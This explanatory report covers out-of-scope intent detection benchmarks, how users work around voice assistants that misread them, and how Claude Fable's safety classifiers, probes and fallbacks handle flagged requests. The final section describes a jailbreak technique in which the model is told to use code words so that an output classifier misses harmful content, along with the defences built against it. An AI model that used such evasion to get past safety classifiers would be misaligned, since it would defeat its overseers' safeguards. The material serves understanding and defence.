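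Part of the explanation is a shortage of examples. The extra class had 100 training examples, against 15,000 for the real intents. Adding another 150 raised BERT's recall from 40% to 59% and Rasa's from 45% to 66%, the best result in the study. Halving the in-scope examples also helped most of the classifiers with an extra class, because out-of-scope examples then made up a larger share of the training data.

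Adding more examples of out-of-scope requests has limited value because these requests have little in common. A hundred ways of asking for a bank balance are a much better guide to the next one than a hundred unsupported requests are to the next unsupported request. This is especially true here because the researchers used different prompts for the training and test requests.

Ordinary text was a poor substitute for examples of unsupported requests. The researchers also trained yes-or-no classifiers with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as additional out-of-scope examples. Compared with the versions in the table, the CNN's recall rose from 26% to 40%, but the MLP's fell from 53% to 32%. Wikipedia sentences don't sound like requests to an assistant, so a classifier may have learned to recognise encyclopedia prose instead of unsupported requests.

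Thresholds need no out-of-scope training examples, but their performance varied widely with the training data. Rasa's recall with a threshold was 31% on the full data, 1% with half the in-scope training examples, and 0% when some intents had more examples than others.

### Far requests, near misses and double requests

Requests can fail to fit a list of intents in three ways. A far request has nothing to do with any of them, as when somebody asks a bank's assistant to find a television programme. A near miss resembles a supported intent but isn't covered by it, as when a customer asks for the cashback rate on a credit card and the assistant can only report how much cashback they have earned. A double request combines two intents, as in "cancel my meeting with Sam, and after that play Phoebe Bridgers". The assistant may support both intents and still fail because it assigns each request only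 one.

Near misses are harder to detect than far requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing intents from a classifier's list and using the requests that belonged to them as near misses. They removed five of the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's banking and credit card domains, choosing ones similar to those they kept. They also removed a random 27 of the 77 intents in Banking77, a collection of questions to an online bank. The far requests were CLINC150's own out-of-scope set. When the researchers checked 100 of those, only four were related to banking and none to credit cards.

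The results below are for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT and generally the best of the five models tested, with ten training examples per intent. Each pair again gives in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

| Intents | Far requests | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 89.2 / 95.6 | 76.6 / 86.4 |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 87.5 / 94.6 | 81.0 / 83.9 |
| Banking77 | 70.3 / 94.0 | 59.7 / 79.1 |

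The researchers chose separate thresholds for far requests and near misses, each to maximize the sum of the two numbers. Both numbers were lower for near misses in every test. The classifier's confidence on near misses overlapped with its confidence on supported requests, so any threshold that caught most near misses also rejected many supported requests.

These recall figures are much higher than Larson and colleagues', but the tasks were different. RoBERTa classified requests into only 10 or 50 intents, and the researchers gave recall as much weight as accuracy when they set its thresholds.

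Near misses are also hard to catch for detectors that use a language model's internal signals. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many supported requests a detector has to reject in order to catch 95% of unsupported ones. One standard method measures how far a request's internal representation is from those of known requests. It had to reject only 0.5% of supported requests when the unsupported ones came from a completely different kind of text, but 83% when the researchers split Banking77's intents into a supported and an unsupported half. Their own detector reduced the 83% to 18%, but it learned from examples of unsupported requests, which a new service may not have. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which used a different kind of internal signal, also found near misses much harder to detect than unrelated requests.

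Harmless biology questions caught by a safety classifier are near misses too, since they resemble the restricted category without belonging to it.

A detector that looks for unfamiliar requests may miss a double request, because each half is familiar. CLINC150's download page, Clinc's *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, states that every request has a single intent, so the dataset doesn't test double requests. They can be common in practice. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a figure of about 52% for their share of one of Amazon's internal datasets.

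Developers can train a classifier to give several labels, but it may learn particular combinations instead of the separate intents. *Known Intents, New Combinations* (Nandy, 2026) tested this with artificial requests built from ten intents, using 27 of the 45 possible pairs for training. Two models, one of them a very small BERT, read the whole request at once. A third learned only from requests with a single intent, then split each new request at joining words such as "and" or "then" and classified the parts separately. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of intents.

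| Test requests | Whole request | Whole request, BERT | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs used in training | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| New pairs | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| New pairs in longer, messier requests | 19% | 49% | 63% |
| New pairs, new phrasing | 16% | 11% | 50% |
| Three intents | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The whole-request models failed completely on requests with three intents because their training data never combined more than two. Splitting the request avoided that problem, but each part still had to resemble the training examples. Real requests are also harder to split than ones made from templates, so the 91% result is probably optimistic.

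Confidence scores may be little help here. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, studied classifiers that send prompts to specialised models, such as one for mathematics and another for code. Trained classifiers were better at fine distinctions, but their uncertainty estimates were less reliable on prompts with mixed intents than those of simpler methods. The simpler methods compared a prompt's internal statistics with typical values for each category.

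The tests of double requests use different measures from the tests of far requests and near misses, so they can't show which kind is hardest overall. They do show that good results on single requests are weak evidence of good results on double ones.

### How far language models have closed the gap

A large language model can classify intents without special training. The developer lists the intents in the prompt, usually with a description of each and an option for "none of these". The model can then use its general knowledge of language to judge whether a request fits any of the intents.

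On CLINC150, a large language model has closed most of the gap between accuracy on supported requests and accuracy on out-of-scope ones. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with the list of intents and no examples. It recognised 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset. It was less accurate on supported requests, at 89.2% against 96.0%, so the overall scores were almost equal.

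Claude could also handle a change in the list of intents. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of the intents and tested it on the other 75, where it scored zero because it had no outputs for the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on each half when given the list of intents for that half.

*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) reports slightly higher recall on the same test requests. AI agents read samples of the requests and wrote their own categories, and a language model then assigned every request to a category or to "out of scope". The model recognised 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 supported ones. A perfect score would not be meaningful, because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. For example, it marks a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents.

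The 2019 scores therefore no longer show what is possible. But CLINC150 has been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on it. Results on private data vary much more.

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, tested 22 models for Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. Nine were decision models, which return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability for each and write no text. The intent test had 618 requests that matched an intent and 144 that matched none, with between 4 and 21 options to choose from. These are some of the results:

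| Model | Supported requests labelled correctly | Unsupported requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| OpenJev | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 77.3% | 0.7% |

Most of the models rarely chose "no intent". OpenJev and JEV were the best of all 22 on supported requests, but they assigned an intent to roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. A company that tested the models only on supported requests would have picked two of the worse ones for unsupported requests. The three models at the top of the table handled unsupported requests much better, but scored about six to nine percentage points lower on supported ones.

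Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised far fewer unsupported requests in the Dialpad data than the older Haiku 4.5 did in CLINC150. The difference probably comes more from the requests and prompts than from the models, so a good score on one list of intents is weak evidence of a good score on another. The Dialpad requests were also synthetic. Laskar and colleagues chose inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better.

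JEV was right 97% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. Of its 14 mistakes at that level, 12 assigned an intent to a request that fit none.

Out-of-scope requests from real users have been harder to detect than those in the public benchmark. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven language models on six collections of real queries, and the best recognised an average of only 64% of the out-of-scope ones. Claude 3 Haiku's recall ranged from 4% to 96% across the collections. These models are now old, but a controlled experiment in the same study helps explain the variation. Detection got worse when the researchers merged narrow intents into broader ones, and when they lengthened the list of intents. A model can more easily fit an unsupported request under a broad description such as "account problems".

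*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test on 6,492 requests from a deployed system with 42 intents. An ordinary classifier picked three candidate intents, and a small language model chose one of them or "out of scope". Extra training on a few examples per intent raised the model's out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. But about half of the requests it rejected as out of scope were for things the system supported.

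At least some language models still handle double requests poorly. *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (2025) compared Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a BERT classifier trained for the task. One common intent was giving details of the restaurant the user wanted. Mistral-7B missed 56% of the messages that contained this intent, and BERT missed 11%. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about today's best models.

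The evidence on near misses is more recent. In another of Laskar and colleagues' tests, a model had to choose which of three help articles answered a customer's question, or reply that none did. The wrong articles presumably came up in a search for that question, so they would often have looked relevant. The best model recognised 77% of the cases with no suitable article, and GPT-5.6-Luna only 28%.

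Löwe and Silcock's remaining errors on CLINC150 include the same kind of mistake. Their system put the question about a credit card's cashback rate in a category for checking a rewards balance. It filed a request to restart a newspaper delivery under orders, while describing that category as only the "closest" fit. It made the opposite mistake with "how can i unfreeze my bank account", which the dataset labels as a question about a blocked account. The agents had described that category as asking why an account was blocked, so the model rejected the request.

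## What did users do when they were misread?

Most people kept trying by repeating the request, speaking more slowly or changing the details, though they tended to keep the main command word. Others fell silent, asked for a human or stopped using the system for that task. Exaggerated speech could cause more errors, and people whose rewording worked learned the system's vocabulary.

### Guessing the right words

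When a voice calendar failed, its users were more likely to guess at another wording than to look at the help on the screen or recall what they knew. Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, watched 12 people use DiscoverCal, a calendar the researchers had built, over three sessions. Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures*, summarise the four kinds of obstacle that these users met:

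- **Unfamiliar intent:** the user asks for something the calendar can't do, or uses wording that it can't match to any intent.
- **Language processing error:** the calendar matches the request to the wrong intent.
- **Failed feedback:** the calendar doesn't make clear what it needs, such as the date and time in a single sentence.
- **System error:** the software has a bug.

Language processing errors were the most common, although the other obstacles were more likely to frustrate or confuse people.

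In a larger study, *Try, Try, Try Again*, Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues (2021) looked at the order in which people tried different tactics. They analysed 2,800 utterances from 50 people who each did ten tasks with an online version of DiscoverCal, and labelled each new attempt with one or more tactics. The examples below are partly invented and assume that the calendar has just failed to understand "Plan an event tomorrow".

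| Tactic | Next attempt |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "Plan an event tomorrow" |
| Simplification | "Plan an event" |
| More information | "Plan an event tomorrow at 3 PM" |
| New keyword | "Create an event tomorrow" |
| Restarting | cancel, then begin the task again |

The researchers then searched for short sequences that many people shared, and kept the 16 most informative. Only one of these includes a new keyword, and in that sequence the user also added information. On a first attempt at a task, people mostly added details, removed some or repeated what they had said.

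Keeping the command word and correcting other details is a poor way to escape a wrong intent if that word caused the error. Somebody who says "plan" to a system whose command is "create" can correct the date several times without getting closer to the right intent. But DiscoverCal displayed a list of example commands, so its users had good reason to trust their keywords. People talking to a speaker without a screen might change theirs sooner.

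The study also sorted the 50 people into four groups by the sequences they used. Twelve "Explicits" broke tasks into more steps and gave fuller information, 16 "Repeaters" often said the same thing again, nine "Guessers" tried almost every tactic, and 13 "Divergers" had no common pattern. Repeaters took longer and needed more utterances than Explicits and Divergers. Repetition may not be what slowed them down, because people who run into more errors also have more occasions to repeat themselves.

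Recordings from homes show the same small changes in wording. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month, and a recorder that saved the minute before and after each use of the word "Alexa". They collected more than 883 requests, and most of the exchanges involved some kind of trouble.

In one recording of a family at dinner, the mother asked Alexa to "set us a family quiz", and Alexa replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question. The reply showed that Alexa had mistaken her instruction for a question, but the family didn't pick up on this. The daughter repeated the request without "us", and the son added "please". The father tried just "family quiz", then "enable family quiz", and Alexa finally offered to enable Neil Family Quiz.

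The family succeeded on the fifth attempt, when they used the word "enable", Amazon's term for switching on a skill. Most people wouldn't use that word to ask for a quiz over dinner. Alexa's replies had been little help, because they all suggested that the problem was with a question.

### Slow and exaggerated speech

People often respond to a recognition error by hyperarticulating, which means speaking more slowly and clearly, with longer pauses and more careful consonants. They do much the same for a human listener who is hard of hearing or in a noisy room, and it generally helps the listener understand.

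Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998), in *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, measured how the speech of 20 people changed when a simulated service for conference registration and car hire made errors. The participants believed the system was real, but a hidden assistant ran it, and a program inserted errors at random in about a fifth of the entries. The screen showed either question marks or the wrong words. For example, when a woman gave her name as Nancy Green, the system entered "Sport Coupe".

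After each error, participants had to enter the same information again. The researchers compared about 638 pairs of utterances with identical words, one from before the error and one from after it:

| Feature | Change after an error |
|---|---|
| Number of pauses | +44% |
| Length of pauses | +40% |
| Hesitations, false starts and similar slips | −38.5% |
| Length of the speech itself, without pauses | +8.5% |
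| Loudness | +0.5% |

People spoke more deliberately and broke their words apart, rather than just talking louder. They responded similarly whether the system had failed to guess or had guessed wrongly.

Oviatt and colleagues describe how this could lead to a "cycle of recognition failure". A recogniser matches sounds against patterns learned from ordinary speech. After an error, the user's exaggerated speech fits those patterns less well, which makes another error more likely and gives the user a reason to exaggerate further. The researchers' experiment couldn't test the whole cycle because its errors occurred at random, regardless of how people spoke.

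An earlier study with a real recogniser provided evidence for the missing step. In *Human-Machine Problem Solving Using Spoken Language Systems (SLS)*, Shriberg, Wade and Price (1992) had people plan air trips by voice. The researchers rated how exaggerated each utterance sounded, without considering how well the system had recognised it. In a group of 24 users, each produced an average of about ten natural utterances, four somewhat exaggerated ones and five strongly exaggerated ones. Thirteen of them produced enough natural and strongly exaggerated utterances to compare, and the system got more of their words wrong in the strongly exaggerated ones.

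The comparison is within each person, so the result isn't just due to people with hard-to-recognise voices exaggerating more. But unlike in Oviatt's experiment, the words weren't identical. People may over-enunciate mainly when a request has already failed, and some of those requests may have been harder to recognise in the first place.

Telling users not to exaggerate their speech helped recognition less than one might hope. Half of the 24 users were told that the system worked best with natural speech. Their speech averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 (fully natural) to 1 (strongly exaggerated), compared with 0.60 for the rest. Their word error rate was also lower, at 18.1% against 22.5%, but with so few people the difference could have been chance. They hesitated and broke off words slightly more often, which may have cancelled part of the benefit.

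### Silence, confusion and requests for a human

Few callers asked a speech system for a human agent in their first reply, and far more said nothing. Witt and Williams (2003), in *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems*, diverted live calls from two phone lines to test different greetings. One line gave technical support to an electronics company's customers, and the other answered questions from a telephone company's employees about passwords, benefits and other personnel matters. Some greetings asked an open question, such as "What can I help you with?", while others listed the choices. The table gives the range across different versions of each greeting.

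| First reply | Electronics, listed choices | Electronics, open question | Personnel, listed choices | Personnel, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to route the call | 47–67% | 31–46% | 71% | 67–73% |
| Silence | 29–45% | 14–39% | 24% | 22–28% |
| Obvious confusion, such as "Hello?" | 2–4% | 18–36% | 4% | 0–3% |
| Request for an agent | 0–1% | 0–3% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Cooperative but unusable | 0–4% | 5–15% | 2% | 0–2% |

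The open question confused many electronics customers but hardly any of the employees. Witt and Williams attribute the difference to familiarity, since the employees knew roughly what their line was for. Only 157 electronics customers heard an open question, so the percentages are rough, but the gap in confusion is too wide to be due to chance.

A year later, the same two researchers studied both real callers and recruited test users in *A Comparison of Dialog Strategies for Call Routing* (Williams and Witt, 2004). They again found that success with open questions varied by subject, while menus did consistently well. If the first prompt failed, a structured second prompt helped people most when they had started with an open question. It helped least when the first prompt had also been structured, presumably because it told them little that was new.

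Callers don't always like being given choices, however. Williams, Shaw and colleagues (2003) tested a retailer's call router in *Preference, perception, and task completion of open, menu-based, and directed prompts*. The open version had the lowest task completion. People liked one directed version best and another least.

Other studies found far more people avoiding the machine, partly because those studies counted different things. At the touch-tone menus described earlier, between a quarter and more than half of callers pressed zero. Speech Technology's *Natural Language Processing* cites a study by West, a call-centre company, in which 10–20% of callers either pressed zero or said nothing when they first heard an open question. A second prompt with an example cut non-responses to 1–3%. But callers who reply don't always give a usable answer, as BBN found with its own second prompt. In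 West's study, about 10% of callers gave long, sometimes rambling answers, often containing several requests.

Silence is hard to interpret because a silent caller may be thinking, waiting for a human to pick up, or deliberately refusing to talk to a machine. Witt and Williams's categories don't separate these cases.

Nearly all of these figures also describe a caller's first reaction, before the system could misread anything. Somebody who presses zero immediately may be acting on bad experiences with other phone systems, or may prefer talking to a person. The figures are therefore good evidence that many callers avoid automation, but they don't measure how many leave because of a particular mistake.

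### Failures without an obvious cause

Users often couldn't tell that a system had chosen the wrong intent. Goetsu and Sakai built a calendar with Amazon's tools for Alexa and had 30 people use it in Japanese. Whenever it failed to process a request, it gave the same reply saying it couldn't understand. The researchers compared what had gone wrong inside the system with what each person thought had gone wrong.

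Two of the three tasks were designed to cause trouble. One required people to give all the details of an event in a single sentence with a particular structure. The other asked them to rename an event "Christmas". Alexa converted that word to December 25, so the calendar treated the new name as a date and picked the wrong intent.

| Task | Most common explanation by users | Mean frustration (1 to 5) |
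|---|---|---|
| Create an event step by step | It misheard me (46%) | 2.73 |
| Create an event in one sentence | It didn't accept my wording (57%) | 3.97 |
| Rename an event "Christmas" | No idea (68%) | 4.40 |

Across all the tasks, participants noticed 189 cases in which the calendar had chosen the wrong intent. In 130 of these, or 68.8%, they could give no reason for the failure. They did better when the calendar had found no matching intent, correctly blaming their wording in 48% of those cases. By the study's totals, the calendar misclassified about 234 requests, so participants did not mention roughly 45 of them.

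The study suggests that people tolerate misheard speech better than failures they can't explain, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Participants rated whole tasks, not single failures, and the Christmas task may have been annoying because sensible rewording didn't help. That could also explain why Myers and colleagues found in 2018 that other obstacles frustrated people more than language processing errors did. Most of Goetsu and Sakai's participants had a computer science background, and people who know less about software would probably find even more of these failures mysterious.

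A later survey did not find that people were more forgiving of misheard speech. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 real failures from users of voice assistants and sorted them into 12 kinds. They then asked 268 regular users to imagine one failure of each kind and rate their confidence in the assistant's ability from 0 to 100. These are some of the averages:

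| Failure | Example | Confidence in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it gives the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6 |
| No understanding | It doesn't recognise a command that worked before | 45.3 |
| Misunderstanding | Asked for the theme from *Halloween*, it plays scary sounds | 42.4 |
| Misheard words | Asked about Murrieta, California, it gives the weather in Marietta, Georgia | 42.3 |
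| Listening too long | It keeps listening until the user turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 |

Misheard words and misunderstood requests did almost the same damage. One study measured frustration during a task, while the other measured trust after people read about a failure. Baughan and colleagues suggest that people are more forgiving when they understand why the assistant failed. The high score for ambiguity fits that explanation, but the low score for misheard words doesn't, because the cause is fairly easy to see in the example.

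### Learning what to say

Workarounds also had longer-term effects, the best measured of which is that people adapted their language to the system's. Shriberg and colleagues compared the first and second travel problems that 24 people solved. The average word error rate fell from 20.4% on the first to 16.1% on the second. The software was the same both times, so the improvement must have come from the users.

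To see whether people had changed their wording, the researchers calculated its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a sentence is to the system's language model. For a sentence of N words, the standard formula is:

perplexity = [p(word 1) × p(word 2) × … × p(word N)]^(−1/N)

Here p is the probability the model gives each word, based on the word before it. If every word has a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20, the same as if each word were picked from 20 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model gives the words in the sentence higher probabilities on average.

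For the 11 people who started with error rates of 20% or more, typical perplexity fell from 25.3 to 19.4, and the error rate fell from 31.3% to 19.6%. The 13 who started with fewer errors didn't improve significantly. Part of the first group's improvement may be chance, because people selected for a bad first result usually do better the next time. But the drop in perplexity makes it likely that they also changed their phrasing. Shriberg and colleagues thought that people probably found phrases that worked and reused them.

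People may then concentrate on trigger words instead of what they need, but this is a further inference. The quiz request is one clear example, and the travel study offers weak support. It compared a fast version of the system that made many errors, a slower and more accurate one, and one that a human secretly operated. Of the people who used the fast version, 33% said they had focused mainly on solving the problem instead of on making the system understand them, compared with 57% and 61% for the other two. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

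### Asking for less

Most of the evidence that people narrow their use to what works comes from their own accounts. In Baughan and colleagues' 12 interviews, people often stopped using an assistant for a task after it failed, kept using it for simpler things, and later tried the task again. One person whose assistant had picked the wrong contact went back to finding contacts by hand for a while. A shopper stopped asking for a particular sweater but still used the assistant to look for groceries. Another person had never gotten the assistant to play songs in Spanish or French, and concluded that it couldn't understand other languages at all.

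In most of these accounts, users retreated only partly and temporarily. Baughan and colleagues discuss bleaker findings from earlier interviews by Luger and Sellen, where repeated failures led people to give up on complex tasks. The 2023 interviewees all used voice assistants at least weekly, so the study would have missed people who had stopped using them.

The survey also asked how much people would trust the assistant with other tasks after a failure. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. The survey had no comparison group that imagined an assistant working properly, so these ratings don't show how much the failures affected trust. Many people might not let even a reliable assistant transfer their money.

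Other sources suggest the same thing but don't measure the effect on individual users. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness* notes that callers use touch-tone systems less as the menus get more complicated, because they become frustrated. Long and Chilton's *AI and Design Opportunities for Smart Speakers* mentions a "lingering sense" that people underuse the technology. A stronger test would compare what the same people ask for before and after a misreading.

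### How workarounds change the data

Developers who collect requests from a live system also collect its users' workarounds, so they may train or test the next version on wording that people adopted because the current version didn't understand them. This effect is an inference, but Shriberg and colleagues measured an important part of it. Errors fell by about a fifth in their second session, and somebody who looked only at the error rates might have wrongly credited the software.

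Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for a quiz in their own words, and it understands 40 of them. A few months later, 50 have learned a phrase that always works, 30 have given up, and 20 still ask in their own words, with the same 40% success rate. The assistant now handles 58 (50 + 8) of the 70 logged requests correctly. Its measured accuracy has risen from 40% to 83%, although a newcomer would still have only a 40% chance of success.

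AT&T and the bank avoided this problem in their first training data because they recorded what callers said to human operators. But data from a system that works perfectly leaves out how people talk after an error. Shriberg and colleagues' recogniser, for example, was trained mainly on sessions in which a hidden human made almost no mistakes, so its training data included little speech from frustrated users. Data from a faulty system has a different flaw, which is that it contains too many of the phrases that happen to get past the system's faults.

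The 30 people who gave up are harder to find, because they no longer appear in the log. A developer could easily mistake their absence for a lack of interest in quizzes. BBN's client could have made the same mistake about its directory service, because so few callers got through the menu to reach it.

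## How do current assistants tie permitted behaviour to a classified request?

Anthropic's design is the most fully documented. Safety classifiers check each exchange with a Claude Fable model, and most flagged requests go to a less capable model. Other designs switch to a scripted reply, block the answer or change the rules for a whole account. Most of these designs classify a request by its topic, because its purpose is often unclear from the wording.

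### What Claude Fable restricts

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable's restrictions come largely from classifiers that run beside the shared model, not from any gap in what it can do.

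At launch in June 2026, Anthropic restricted three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The list has since changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current one:

| Area | Examples | Result of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | building malware or attack tools | fallback to Opus 4.8 |
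| Dual-use biology | virology, toxicology, drug design | fallback to Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | systems for training a model across many machines | fallback to Opus 5 |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | attempts to expose its summarised thinking | outright block |

The same label can lead to different results on different models, because Anthropic matches the restrictions to each model's capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a dual-use toxicology question sends a user of Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, but a user who starts on Opus 5 gets an answer. TeliaSonera's phone router similarly kept the label separate from the resulting action.

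Fable itself can also decline a request, because of its training. Anthropic distinguishes this from a classifier block, and developers can tell the two apart by a category code in the response.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

AT&T and the bank trained their routers on what real callers had said. Anthropic trains its classifier on artificial data that it generates from written rules, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these rules as statements in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. For instance, they allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

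The cybersecurity classifiers need more than this, because some users try to get past them with techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how the developers began with a collection of harmful exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks they worry about most. They then ran automated attackers against the classifiers and added those attacks to the training data, over several rounds. They gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because they think these make widespread abuse possible.

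Working from rules makes policy easier to change, because nobody has to relabel old examples by hand. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed its biology restrictions in August 2026 by rewriting the constitution. Staff spelled out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

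Rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. AT&T's training data included what real callers said, even when no designer had imagined it. Examples generated from a constitution probably contain fewer unexpected cases, which may be one reason Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests.

### Two checks on each exchange

Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind checked the user's messages and the model's answers separately. Attackers evaded them by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for the chemicals in a recipe. The classifier that checked the answer didn't receive this instruction, so it classified the answer as harmless.

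*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. In tests by people trying to break the system, this classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. The paper therefore splits the work into two stages. A lighter first check screens all traffic, and the exchange classifier examines only suspicious exchanges. The whole system added about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

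The first check is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses and discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers (a) by a learned weight (w) and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The constant b shifts the score up or down. Training sets the weights so that restricted exchanges get high scores. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and Anthropic expects it to be harder to fool than a check on the text alone. For cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, the probe flags any exchange that seems related to the subject. A separate language model trained as a classifier then reads the flagged exchanges, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

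To illustrate how the stages combine, using invented numbers, suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose the second classifier then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

harmful exchanges caught = 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%

harmless exchanges flagged = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms only trigger a check by the second classifier. But harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach that classifier, so the system can't catch more than 99% of harmful exchanges. Unlike the bank router's follow-up questions, this second step doesn't involve the user.

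A phone router usually judged what the caller had just said, but Fable's classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files, web search results and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote, such as a news article in the search results about an outbreak. The classifiers can also interrupt an answer the model has already begun.

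### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests the safety margin, and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being flagged. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The reasoning resembles the calculation for call routers, but with very different stakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the loss from missing a harmful request and F the loss from flagging a harmless one. Flagging is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a threshold of:

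p = F / (F + M)

As an invented example, if missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the classifier should flag any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. Of the requests right at that threshold, 99 in 100 are harmless, so even a well-trained classifier may flag many harmless requests by design. As with the call routers, this calculation only works if the scores are accurate estimates of probability.

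A fallback also makes each false alarm less harmful, because Anthropic considers an answer from Opus a far better experience than an outright refusal. If the fallback cuts F to a quarter, the best threshold in the example drops from 1% to about 0.25%, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories behind the margin, with long lists of examples. These are a few:

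| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, turning a software flaw into a working attack | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging, installing security updates, studying how existing malware works | allow, apart from some errors |

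Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. It's ordinary work for security professionals, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Most of the margin is in the third row. Anthropic doesn't consider those requests very worrying, but blocks many of them so that fewer second-row requests get through.

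The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. They would need a more serious jailbreak to get through the whole margin and reach anything dangerous.

### Fallback, notice and retry

If a pharmacology student asks Fable a toxicology question in the Claude app and a classifier flags it, the app by default runs the same request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. It shows a notice of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

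The student then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. If they do, Fable's classifiers may flag the conversation again, because the original question is still in it. Anthropic advises editing the earlier message before retrying, much the same rewording that users of voice assistants had to work out for themselves. If the student turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model. They can also report a mistaken flag with a feedback button, which may improve the classifier later but doesn't get them Fable's answer now.

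Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up the fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that otherwise they receive only a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio" or "cyber" and a short explanation. If they switch the fallback on, the system stores for about an hour which model took over and can send later messages in that conversation to that model without trying Fable first. This avoids repeated, predictable refusals, but a harmless follow-up question may go to the weaker model because of an earlier message. These later answers don't mark the handover, though they do name the model that produced them, so developers have to read that field to keep users informed.

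A false positive can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable writes anything, including those flagged for biology and for the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it charges in the categories where it measured the fewest false positives as of September 2026.

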